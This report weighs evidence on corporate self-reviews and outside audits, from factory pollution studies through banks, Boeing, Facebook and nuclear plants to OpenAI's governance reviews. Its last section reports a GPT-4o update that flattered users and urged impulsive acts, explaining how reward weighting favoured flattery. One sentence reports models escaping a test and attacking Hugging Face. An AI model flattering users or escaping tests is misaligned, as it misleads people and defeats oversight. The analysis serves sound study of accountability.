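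Short prefers an explanation based on motives. She told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that threats turn honest self-regulation into a game of cat and mouse, and that voluntary programs can't last unless some people in the company simply want to do the right thing. She also said that audits imposed in enforcement settlements, now common in many fields, do not help. James Salzman, a law professor who had been an environmental manager at S.C. Johnson, agreed in the same article that a self-audit needs the support of senior managers, who are less likely to give it "at gunpoint". But he added that heavy penalties generally improve compliance.

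Selection is a simpler explanation. Regulators have most reason to threaten the plants they trust least, and threats bring in companies that would never have volunteered. Imagine that 20 companies adopt self-policing willingly and 15 of them follow through. A threat then persuades 40 reluctant companies to adopt it, and 10 of those follow through. The success rate is 75 percent among the willing companies and 25 percent among the threatened ones, so threats look harmful. But the number of companies that follow through has risen from 15 to 25. Threatened companies' lower rate of follow-through is therefore a good reason to distrust their reviews, but a weaker reason to stop threatening them. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

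Andrew King, who co-wrote the chemical industry study, puts more weight on coercion. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he writes that effective self-regulation relies on pressure from nongovernmental organizations or the threat of government regulation, and often on third parties who check compliance. This need not contradict Short and Toffel. A standing threat to regulate an industry with bad results is more like surveillance than an order to adopt a program, because the industry can lift the threat only by improving its results or persuading people that it has.

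Randomized inspections provide better evidence on the effect of monitoring, because neither the regulator's suspicions nor the company's virtues affect the comparison. California's workplace safety agency used to randomly select some of the firms it inspected in dangerous industries. In a 2012 article in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected firms, and the cost of injuries by 26 percent more. This result is hard to reconcile with Meyer and Rowan's theory that inspection is largely a ceremony, but it fits Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, since the inspectors could impose fines.

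Extra inspections achieved much less in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in *Econometrica* in 2018 on an experiment in which the state's pollution regulator raised inspections at randomly chosen plants to the prescribed minimum. These plants became more than twice as likely to be inspected and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but their average pollution did not fall significantly. The regulator usually reserved severe punishment for extreme polluters, and the extra inspections found no more of them, apparently because its officers were already good at finding them. Plants with moderate violations therefore learned that inspectors would cite them but do little else. Monitoring seems to change behavior only when the people being monitored expect consequences for what inspectors find.

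### Voluntary programs with and without outside checks

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program of self-regulation, began with very little monitoring. The industry's American trade association created it in 1989, when public opinion of the industry was falling, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but let each company set its own targets, much as AI developers do in their safety frameworks. King and Lenox remark that a company could have met the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member described the association's approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled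 none at the time of the study.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level expected for a plant of its size and type. The companies that joined the program were larger and better known than their peers, and dirtier to begin with. After joining, they improved more slowly than companies outside it.

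It is less clear how much the program contributed to this gap. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference between members and other firms. But few firms joined or left during the period, so this stricter test had little data from which to detect an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look worse. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that the program did harm, but are more confident that it did not help.

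Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so the trade association could have made the program look much more successful with a simple before-and-after comparison. But after 1989 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among firms outside the program and by only about 2 among its members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have shifted the attention of campaigners and officials from members to other firms. They liken membership to insurance, because after an accident a company could cite the code as proof that it had not been negligent.

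A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), supports the more pessimistic reading. It used a longer run of data, covering 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, and addressed self-selection differently, with *instrumental variables*, factors that influence whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect how much it pollutes. It estimated that membership increased a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. That estimate is reliable only if the chosen factors affect pollution solely through membership, which nobody can fully verify.

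Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a debate over voluntary environmental programs in which some researchers find them quite effective and others, "with equal conviction", find them ineffective or worse. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides (2008) statistically pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that participants did not improve their environmental performance more than nonparticipants did. They also noted that the vast majority of the programs lacked even rudimentary monitoring and performance standards. The average result for such programs is therefore weak evidence of what a well-monitored one could do. Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, pooled 103 studies of 23 programs to examine how far the rigor of a program's own rules determines its results.

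ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, has done better than Responsible Care. An outside certifier has to confirm that a facility meets the standard. In *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, Toffel found that ISO 14001 attracted facilities that already polluted less than their peers, and that they improved further after adopting it. Responsible Care had attracted dirtier companies, which then failed to catch up. This contrast fits the theory of costly signals. Responsible Care made independent third-party certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. But ISO 14001 differs from the early Responsible Care in many ways besides verification, so comparing the two can't show how much verification contributed.

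### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A facility that wants ISO 14001 certification normally hires its own certifier, and a certifier who fails too many clients may lose business. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested how much this conflict of interest matters in an earlier experiment in Gujarat, published in 2013 in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. The state already required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plants chose and paid themselves.

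Under this system, the auditors' reports were largely worthless. Their readings clustered just below the legal limit, but independent engineers who measured the same smokestacks often found pollution well above it. A review of procedure would have found no problems, because the auditors had made their visits and the regulator had received the forms.

For two years the researchers and the state regulator ran a different auditing system at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned an auditor to each plant by lottery, so plants could no longer choose a lenient one. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant. Engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

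Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure. The reduction came mainly from the plants with the highest emissions, which had the most to lose once the regulator received accurate numbers. The experiment is the strongest available evidence that independent auditing can change outcomes, because the researchers assigned the reform at random and measured pollution themselves.

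However, the reform combined several changes, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the lottery, the central fund or the repeat measurements. It therefore does not establish that moving the money through a neutral fund is enough. Auditors in Gujarat also knew that an engineer might measure the same chimney again, and truthful reports reached a regulator with the power to close plants. The later experiment with extra inspections, which had the same regulator and the same four researchers, shows that additional visits can do little when they bring no additional penalties.

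In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Andrea Hugill analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply global brands. Here too, auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

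These auditors were not assigned at random, so suppliers that volunteer to pay may simply run better factories. The researchers also could not see the violations that auditors missed, whereas the engineers in Gujarat could. But the payment result agrees with the experiment, and the result about returning auditors points to a problem that changing who pays would not fix. Auditors seem to become more lenient, or at least less observant, as they get to know a factory, even though that knowledge should help them find its problems. The usual remedy is to rotate auditors, which loses some of what they have learned.

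### What carries over to a handful of AI developers

Researchers cannot repeat these studies on AI companies because there are too few companies. Suppose six developers review themselves candidly and six do not. Suppose also that each developer in the second group has 1.7 serious incidents a year, the average number of releases at the plants in Toffel and Short's study, and that candid review reduces incidents by 20 percent, the effect they found. After five years, the expected totals would be 51 incidents without candid review and about 41 with it. If candid review had no effect, chance would still produce a difference of roughly that size about three times in ten. The companies would also differ in size, products and much else, and it would be impossible to match each one with a closely similar company.

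The lack of an agreed measure is at least as serious. Factories had to report emissions of hundreds of named chemicals on a common form, and researchers could weight them by toxicity. AI developers have no comparable unit to report, and each company largely decides for itself what counts as an incident. King and Lenox observed that even many ordinary industries kept so few public records that a study like theirs would be almost impossible. Government agencies have had the same trouble with their own programs. The US workplace safety agency had run a voluntary compliance program since 1982, but congressional auditors found in 2004 that it still lacked the data to fully assess its voluntary programs.

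Regression to the mean also applies to AI developers, so readers should be wary when a company reviews itself after its worst quarter and then announces an improvement. But AI developers are less steady than the thousand plants, because their models become more capable and do more unsupervised work every few months. A company's incidents may rise after an excellent review simply because it is running ten times as many agents. Comparing incidents before and after a review can therefore mislead in either direction. Dividing by the number of agents or tasks only partly corrects this, since the tasks change too.

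The finding about poor records weakens the hope that scandal will produce reform. Companies face the most pressure to review themselves after they have behaved badly, but among American factories, the ones with poor records were the least likely to follow through. It is uncertain how well this applies to AI, because a factory with repeated violations may lack money or competent managers, whereas the leading AI developers have plenty of both. The comparison is closer if companies with poor records fail to follow through because they don't care enough.

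The difference between monitoring and threats depends less on the industry. A developer can satisfy a demand for a published safety framework just by writing one. Regular checks on when tests ended and when staff began using the model are more likely to change what engineers do, provided that a bad result has consequences. Short's suggestion that activists can help monitor companies works less well for AI developers than for factories, where neighbors can smell a leak. Campaigners have no way to see how a company uses an unreleased model internally.

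Some parts of the Gujarat reform would be easier to apply to AI evaluation than others. A common fund could pay evaluators, and a second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's tests. Assigning evaluators by lottery would be harder, because Gujarat had many auditors who could all take the same standard measurements, while very few groups can assess a frontier model and they are good at different things. Gujarat's auditors also compared a number with a legal limit. Most AI risks have no such limit, so an evaluator can be lenient without reporting anything false, by choosing an easier test or describing the result more gently. The second team would not catch this unless it could choose its own tests.

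Experiments may still be possible despite the small number of companies, because a single developer generates many agent sessions, monitoring alerts and requests for exceptions to its rules. An outside evaluator could randomly select some of a company's internal projects for surprise checks, tell staff that only certain teams will be checked, and compare how often the teams follow the rules. Staff would talk to each other, which could affect the comparison, and a result from one company might not hold at another. But the experiment would test daily practice directly, and it would need only one developer willing to let an outsider make the random selection.

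## Case histories of ordered self-reviews in banking, aviation, social media and nuclear power

Case histories cover very few organizations, but they show what happens inside an organization between a scandal and its next failure, which averages over thousands of factories leave out. Australian banks, Boeing, Facebook and the American nuclear industry all had to examine themselves under outside pressure, and enough years have passed to see the results.

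### Australian banks after the Commonwealth Bank inquiry

In 2017 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, insurers and pension funds, set up an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank after a run of scandals. The inquiry reported in May 2018, blaming complacency, insularity and a management style so collegial that colleagues hesitated to criticize one another. APRA then asked the boards of 36 large institutions whether they had the same weaknesses. Each board had to endorse its institution's answer, but APRA let the boards choose the method because it saw their choice as a sign of how seriously they took the task.

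A year later, APRA's *Self-assessments of governance, accountability and culture* (2019) found that most institutions had examined themselves critically, and that many had hired consultants to challenge their findings. A small number had treated the exercise as a formality, on the grounds that a giant bank's problems could not apply to them. Only a few of the 36 assessments contained anything new. Boards and executives said they already knew about most of the weaknesses they listed, and some had persisted for years while other projects took priority.

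Boards were most lenient when assessing themselves. Many wrote that their institution had strong executives, a board that challenged management appropriately and a good tone from the top, even as they admitted to failings in most or all of the areas the inquiry had criticized. Most institutions denied being complacent or insular. APRA wondered whether directors and senior managers had a blind spot about their own effectiveness.

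The institutions promised long lists of fixes, mainly to systems, reporting and documentation. Only a minority proposed to address behavior, such as employees' fear of speaking up. APRA warned that the institutions had generally described symptoms without working out the causes, so the problems might return.

In July 2019 APRA (2019) raised the minimum capital of three major banks, ANZ, National Australia Bank (NAB) and Westpac, by A$500 million each until they had closed the gaps they had reported. Unlike a fine, a capital add-on lets the bank keep the money, but the bank has to hold it as a cushion against losses, which leaves less to lend or pay out. ANZ's *APRA to apply additional operational risk capital requirement* (2019) put the effect at 0.18 percentage points of the bank's main capital ratio. Because APRA relied on the banks' self-reviews, a bank might have hoped to avoid the add-on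 by being less candid. APRA reduced that temptation by challenging the findings and asking for more evidence.

| Bank | Highest capital add-on | When APRA lifted it |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | A$1 billion, from 2018 | Half in 2020, the rest in September 2022 |
| NAB | A$500 million, from 2019 | March 2024 |
| Westpac | A$1 billion, from December 2019 | Half in July 2024, the rest later |
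| ANZ | A$1 billion, from April 2025 | Not lifted by April 2026, with a new repair plan at an early stage |

APRA (2022) lifted the last of Commonwealth Bank's capital add-on after checking that the bank's fixes were likely to last. APRA (2024) was satisfied that NAB had dealt with the issues in its self-assessment. Both are a supervisor's judgments about management, not measurements of harm to customers, but APRA could have withheld its approval.

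When Westpac reassessed itself in 2020, it described its progress since 2018 as only "incremental". APRA (2020) agreed, concluding that the bank had failed to deliver the expected improvements after almost two years of work. APRA obtained a court-enforceable undertaking under which an independent reviewer reported directly to APRA and the pay of named executives depended partly on results. APRA eventually found that Westpac had met its obligations. According to APRA's *Court Enforceable Undertaking* (2020), the bank had also admitted more than 23 million breaches of money-laundering law and received a A$1.3 billion penalty. Most of those breaches happened before the first self-assessment, so they are poor evidence of whether it changed anything.

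ANZ identified its weaknesses well but did not resolve them. In August 2019 its chairman, David Gonski, said the bank had found complacency, short-term fixes and teams that did not always speak up, as Simpkins reported in *ANZ chairman spills on self-assessment* (2019). In March 2022 the bank attested to APRA that it had completed most of its planned actions. In 2024, problems with staff conduct and risk management emerged in its markets division. APRA's *Court Enforceable Undertaking* (2025) lists weaknesses the regulator still observed across the bank and notes that ANZ had identified many similar ones in 2018.

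An outside review then found complacency, insularity and a reluctance to deliver bad news. The review also helps explain how ANZ completed so many actions without fixing the problem. According to ANZ's *Root Cause Analysis Summary* (2025), staff delivered projects in a "mechanical" way, and managers moved teams and money elsewhere before the results were secure. A reviewer who counted completed actions would have missed this decoupling of practice from purpose.

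ANZ has begun a new remediation program under close supervision. Promontory's *Independent Review of Australia and New Zealand Bank's Root Cause Remediation Plan* (2026) judged the program on track, although Promontory, a consulting firm, had confirmed the completion of only one of the program's 151 activities. Promontory wants ANZ's own risk staff to test whether risks have fallen as well as whether activities have finished. But Promontory's record at the bank is a reason for caution. Capital Brief reports that ANZ had hired the firm before, and that it gave positive reports on the bank's progress during the period of a bond trading scandal.

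### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Regulators around the world grounded the model, and in April 2019 a committee of Boeing's directors began reviewing how the company designed and developed its airplanes. According to Boeing (2019), its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, initiated the review. AirInsight quotes the committee's task as being to "confirm the effectiveness of our policies and processes", wording that presupposed they were effective.

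Five months later, Boeing (2019) announced the results under a headline in which Muilenburg and the directors reaffirmed the company's commitment to safety. The recommendations went well beyond reassurance. The board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee to oversee the safe design, manufacture and operation of Boeing's products. It recommended a Product and Services Safety organization to investigate anonymous safety concerns and undue pressure on staff. It also recommended that engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to the managers of individual businesses, and that Boeing re-examine its assumptions about how pilots use the flight deck.

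The new committee filled a gap. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors, partly because the shareholders had credibly alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for airplane safety before the crashes. But the committee was a change in procedure, and only people who could talk to the workforce could find out whether practice had changed too.

In a 2020 law, Congress required the Federal Aviation Administration to convene a panel of outside experts to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents and interviewed more than 250 people. In its February 2024 report, it described a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company on safety. Many employees did not understand their part in the company's safety management system, and some doubted that they could report problems without retaliation.

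The panel's findings also concern specific recommendations from 2019. The directors had wanted the employees who certify airplanes on the FAA's behalf to report to the new safety organization. The panel found that reorganizing this group had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere with its members, but that retaliation was still possible through salaries and furlough rankings. The 2020 law had also restricted interference, so the improvement can't be credited to the directors alone. On the flight deck, the panel still found too little input from pilots and too little attention to human factors, the study of how people use and misuse equipment.

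In January 2024, while the expert panel was finishing its work, a door plug covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, killing no one. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to make a repair, and that the plane left the factory without the four bolts meant to secure it. In 2025 the board attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also faulted the FAA for ineffective oversight.

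Even an excellent review in 2019 might not have prevented this, because the review covered design and the missing bolts were a production fault. Leaving out production was itself a weakness. Ed Pierson, a former manager at the 737 factory, told a congressional committee in December 2019 that he had warned executives about dangerous conditions there before the first crash and had later written to the board. The new safety committee was responsible for manufacturing from the start, so Boeing had more than four years to look at the problem. In that time it created new reporting lines and safety bodies, but practice on the factory floor did not improve enough.

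### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, admitted to "a bunch of mistakes" but said the company had a good history of giving people control over their information. Under a settlement that became final in August 2012, Facebook had to run a comprehensive privacy program and pay an outside professional to assess it every two years for 20 years.

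Facebook appointed two chief privacy officers and set up reviews of new products before their release. The order called for an assessor to describe the company's privacy controls, explain why they were suitable and certify that they worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of protection. Facebook chose the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), subject to the FTC's approval. Such assessors typically start from the company's own description of its controls and test whether the company applies them. PwC found the controls effective in its first report, covering the six months to February 2013, and again for the periods ending in 2015 and 2017.

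During the second of those periods, a Cambridge academic named Aleksandr Kogan collected data through a personality quiz on Facebook. About 300,000 people installed the app, but Facebook's rules at the time also let it collect information about their friends, so it gathered data on as many as 87 million people. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper in December 2015, removed the app and asked for assurances that the data had been deleted. The public learned the scale of the data collection in March 2018. The version the FTC released of PwC's report on the period that included December 2015 contained no sign of the incident.

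Much of the collection was within Facebook's rules, so a compliance review could reasonably have found nothing wrong with it. In an adequacy review, the assessor would have had to ask whether letting an app collect data about people who never installed it was compatible with protecting their privacy. Kogan then passed the data on, although developers had promised Facebook in writing not to do so. To judge that promise as a control, an assessor would have needed to see what happened to developers who broke it.

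In its 2019 complaint, the FTC alleged that Facebook had enforced its rules on developers inconsistently, taking into account how much money an offending developer brought in. It also alleged that Facebook did not screen developers before giving them access to users' data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the case. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it too lenient.

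The new terms for assessors are more informative about self-reviews than the size of the penalty. An assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on assertions by Facebook's management. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, whom the FTC can approve or remove. In 2023 the FTC said that the first assessment under these terms had identified several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program. It proposed further restrictions on the company, by then called Meta, which disputed the FTC's allegations. The program may have been no worse than when PwC approved it, but the assessor had firmer instructions to look for faults.

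### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that people in the industry had come to believe their plants were safe enough, and that this belief had to change. It recommended tighter government regulation and told the industry to set and police its own standards. By the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do so. The utilities reaffirmed that private companies could run reactors safely, but did not claim to be running them well enough already.

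INPO sends a team of experienced operators, including people from other utilities, to each plant about every two years. The team spends days watching staff work in the control room and on the plant floor. It then gives the plant a confidential rating and reports to the utility's chief executive. INPO also accredits training programs and circulates lessons from accidents and near misses.

The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' shared fate, since a second serious accident anywhere might have closed every reactor in the country. If, hypothetically, 50 utilities each had a 0.1 percent annual chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident in a year would be about 4.9 percent. A utility that eliminated the risk at its own plants would still face about 98 percent of that danger from the others,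 so it would have good reason to want their plants inspected.

Rees describes annual meetings where chief executives heard how their plants compared. A poor rating embarrassed an executive in front of colleagues whose own businesses depended on that plant improving. The industry's mutual insurer added financial pressure by requiring INPO membership for coverage and taking the ratings into account when setting premiums.

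This pressure had limits, as Rees shows with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticized the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that senior management was at fault, and the top executives left the following year. Rees concludes that industry pressure worked because it was backed by a government regulator that could close plants.

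Performance improved greatly in the following decades. The World Nuclear Association, a trade body, reports that significant safety events per American reactor fell from 2.38 in 1985 to 0.10 in 1997. American reactors produced 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Output is an imperfect measure of safety, but the two are related because a plant that keeps breaking down has to stop often.

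It is uncertain how much of this is due to INPO. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined at roughly the same time, so there is no comparison group like the one Toffel and Short had for factories. The NRC also tightened its rules and stationed inspectors at plants, and operators gained experience. In a 2012 study, the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram attributed a 10 percent rise in some reactors' operating performance to electricity deregulation and ownership consolidation.

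The system has also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, down to a thin inner lining. An NRC task force concluded that the agency, the plant's owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on earlier warnings. INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which probably encourages frank discussion but prevents outsiders from checking how often its evaluators overlook something.

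### What separates the cases

| Case | Who decided what to examine | Who could act on a bad result | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian institutions | Their boards, within APRA's broad request | APRA | NAB and Westpac satisfied APRA; ANZ had not by April 2026 |
| Boeing, 2019 | The company and its directors | Mainly the directors | Some protection for certifying staff; failures in safety culture and production |
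| Facebook, 2012–2017 | Largely Facebook, within the FTC's order | The FTC, if it learned of the problem | Misuse of data that assessments did not reveal |
| Nuclear plants | INPO, on behalf of all the utilities | Other utilities, the insurer and the NRC | Large improvement, from several causes |

The cases differ most clearly in who chose what to examine. INPO's teams watched operators at work, whereas Boeing's directors reviewed design while problems were developing in a factory, and PwC tested controls that Facebook had described. The Gujarat trial, which stopped plants from choosing their own auditors, suggests that this difference matters, but INPO and PwC also differ in many other ways.

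A strong regulator was not enough by itself. APRA made the same request of ANZ, NAB and Westpac and gave each the same initial penalty, a capital add-on of A$500 million. NAB finished its repairs in under five years, while ANZ's weaknesses persisted. APRA doubled Westpac's add-on within five months and soon bound the bank to a court-enforceable plan, but left ANZ's add-on unchanged for five years. NAB succeeded without any escalation, although the contrast between Westpac and ANZ might suggest that pressure has to increase when progress stalls, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

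New leadership may also have helped. The chief executives of Commonwealth Bank, NAB and Westpac all left in 2018 or 2019, while ANZ's stayed until 2025. Executives at Peach Bottom also had to leave. Boeing is a counterexample. Its board dismissed Muilenburg in December 2019, but the company's safety culture was still poor four years later. His successor, David Calhoun, had been on the board since 2009 and so was not an outsider.

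INPO is the most attractive model for AI developers and the hardest to copy. Nuclear utilities in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so they lost little by sharing their methods. The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which proposed a similar institute for offshore drilling in 2011, acknowledged that oil companies compete with one another and guard their technology much more closely. The same is true of AI developers. They may share the nuclear industry's fear that one company's disaster would lead to regulation of them all, but a leading developer might also expect to win customers from a rival that had to stop.

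Four cases cannot show how often ordered self-reviews work. Boeing and Facebook are famous because something went wrong after their reviews, and INPO is famous as a success, so counting them would repeat the error that Power's critics found in *The Audit Society*. The Australian group is better evidence because APRA chose its 36 institutions before anyone knew how they would do, but detailed public accounts of what happened afterward exist mainly for the largest banks.

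The cases are more useful for testing sweeping claims, which a single exception can disprove. NAB shows that an organization can assess itself on a regulator's orders and then make repairs that satisfy the regulator. ANZ shows that identifying problems honestly does not guarantee that they will be fixed, even with outside experts and a financial penalty. Facebook received three favorable assessments in a row while lacking adequate control over what developers did with its users' data.

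## AI companies' reviews after boardroom and product scandals

AI developers have a shorter record than banks or airlines, but two of them had scandals long enough ago to show what followed their reviews. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, examined its governance in 2024 and a failed product update in 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, investigated its chatbot Grok twice in 2025, and a larger scandal over sexualized images followed that winter.

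### OpenAI's governance after Altman's dismissal

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed the president, Greg Brockman, from the board. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days the company agreed to take Altman back under a new board. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw a review of these events. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale (OpenAI, 2023). Both had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, so they were poorly placed to conclude that he should not have returned.

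WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024). According to the summary, the lawyers found that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had not dismissed him over concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the board had been entitled to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it. The new board expressed "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman and returned Altman to the board.

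The lawyers also concluded that the old board's public statement, which accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the directors, had accurately described their reasons for dismissing him. So the lawyers accepted that the directors had acted on this belief, but the summary does not show whether the belief was true. In May 2024 Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on a podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor replied that the review had found no product safety concerns behind the decision. Both accounts could be true, since directors can lose trust in an executive over what he tells them about safety without believing that any product is dangerous. The full report might show how closely the lawyers looked into this.

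With the summary, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, more board committees and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. These are changes in wording and procedure, though the hotline could change practice if people used it and someone acted on their reports. Two months later, Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened in its exit paperwork to take back departing employees' vested equity unless they promised not to criticize the company. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the clause but should have. OpenAI dropped the clause. WilmerHale had been asked to explain the events of one weekend, so it could have done that well and still missed how the company treated its critics.

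In May 2024, Jan Leike, who had co-led one of OpenAI's main safety teams, resigned. He said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over the company's "core priorities" (Fortune, 2024). The board soon formed a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's safeguards. Six of the nine initial members, including Altman, worked for OpenAI, so they were reviewing processes they ran themselves (OpenAI, 2024).

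OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) set out the recommendations of its safety committee, which became an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. TIME reported that Altman, Taylor and the staff experts would step down from it. Company leaders would brief the members on safety tests before major releases, and the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee would also approve a new safety framework with clear criteria for launching a model.

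Other recommendations were too vague to check. OpenAI promised to "look for more ways" to explain its safety work and to "explore more opportunities" for independent testing. It could reject every testing opportunity it explored without breaking that promise.

The power of OpenAI's committee to delay a release is a real change in procedure, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware included it in a 2025 agreement with the company. It is much harder to tell whether the power changed practice. OpenAI said the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model released in September 2024, but not whether the members had asked for changes. If the committee never delays a release, the models may have been ready, staff may have fixed problems early because they expected questions, or the members may have deferred to the executives who briefed them. To distinguish these explanations,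 an outsider would need a list of the releases the committee considered, the concerns its members raised and what the company did about each one.

The committee also depends on the people who measure the risks. At OpenAI, the preparedness team did much of that work, assessing whether models could cause catastrophes and designing safeguards against them. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the departing head of safety. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

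An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," according to an update in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. The Next Web, which had repeated the story, admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

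Both accounts say that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The accounts differ on whether these staff still form a team, but the more important question is whether anyone combines their separate assessments. A model might be only moderately worrying on biology and on hacking, but much more worrying to someone who sees both results. Jain may well be combining the assessments. An organization chart would not show whether this happens, but the documents that reached Kolter's committee before the next major release probably would.

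### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later. In a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to refine its training methods and the model's standing instructions. It published a much fuller post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

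OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The April update made several changes, including adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

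An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 20 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each add 20 percentage points to the weight of users' ratings would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would favor flattery.

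OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy, even though its researchers were studying related problems. The model did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial liked it. However, some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

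OpenAI's post-mortem is unusually frank. Admitting that the model flattered people did the company little harm, since users had already seen it happen. But outsiders could hardly have discovered that testers had expressed doubts and that the company had launched anyway, and admitting this can help a plaintiff. That risk makes the admission the most informative part of the post-mortem. The post-mortem is still the company's own account, and no outsider checked it against internal records.

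The promised changes were mostly to procedure. OpenAI said it would treat behavioral problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and user trials looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, let volunteers try some updates early, announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Outsiders can easily check the announcements. The promise most closely related to what went wrong was to act on testers' concerns, and outsiders can't see whether OpenAI has ever blocked a launch because of them.

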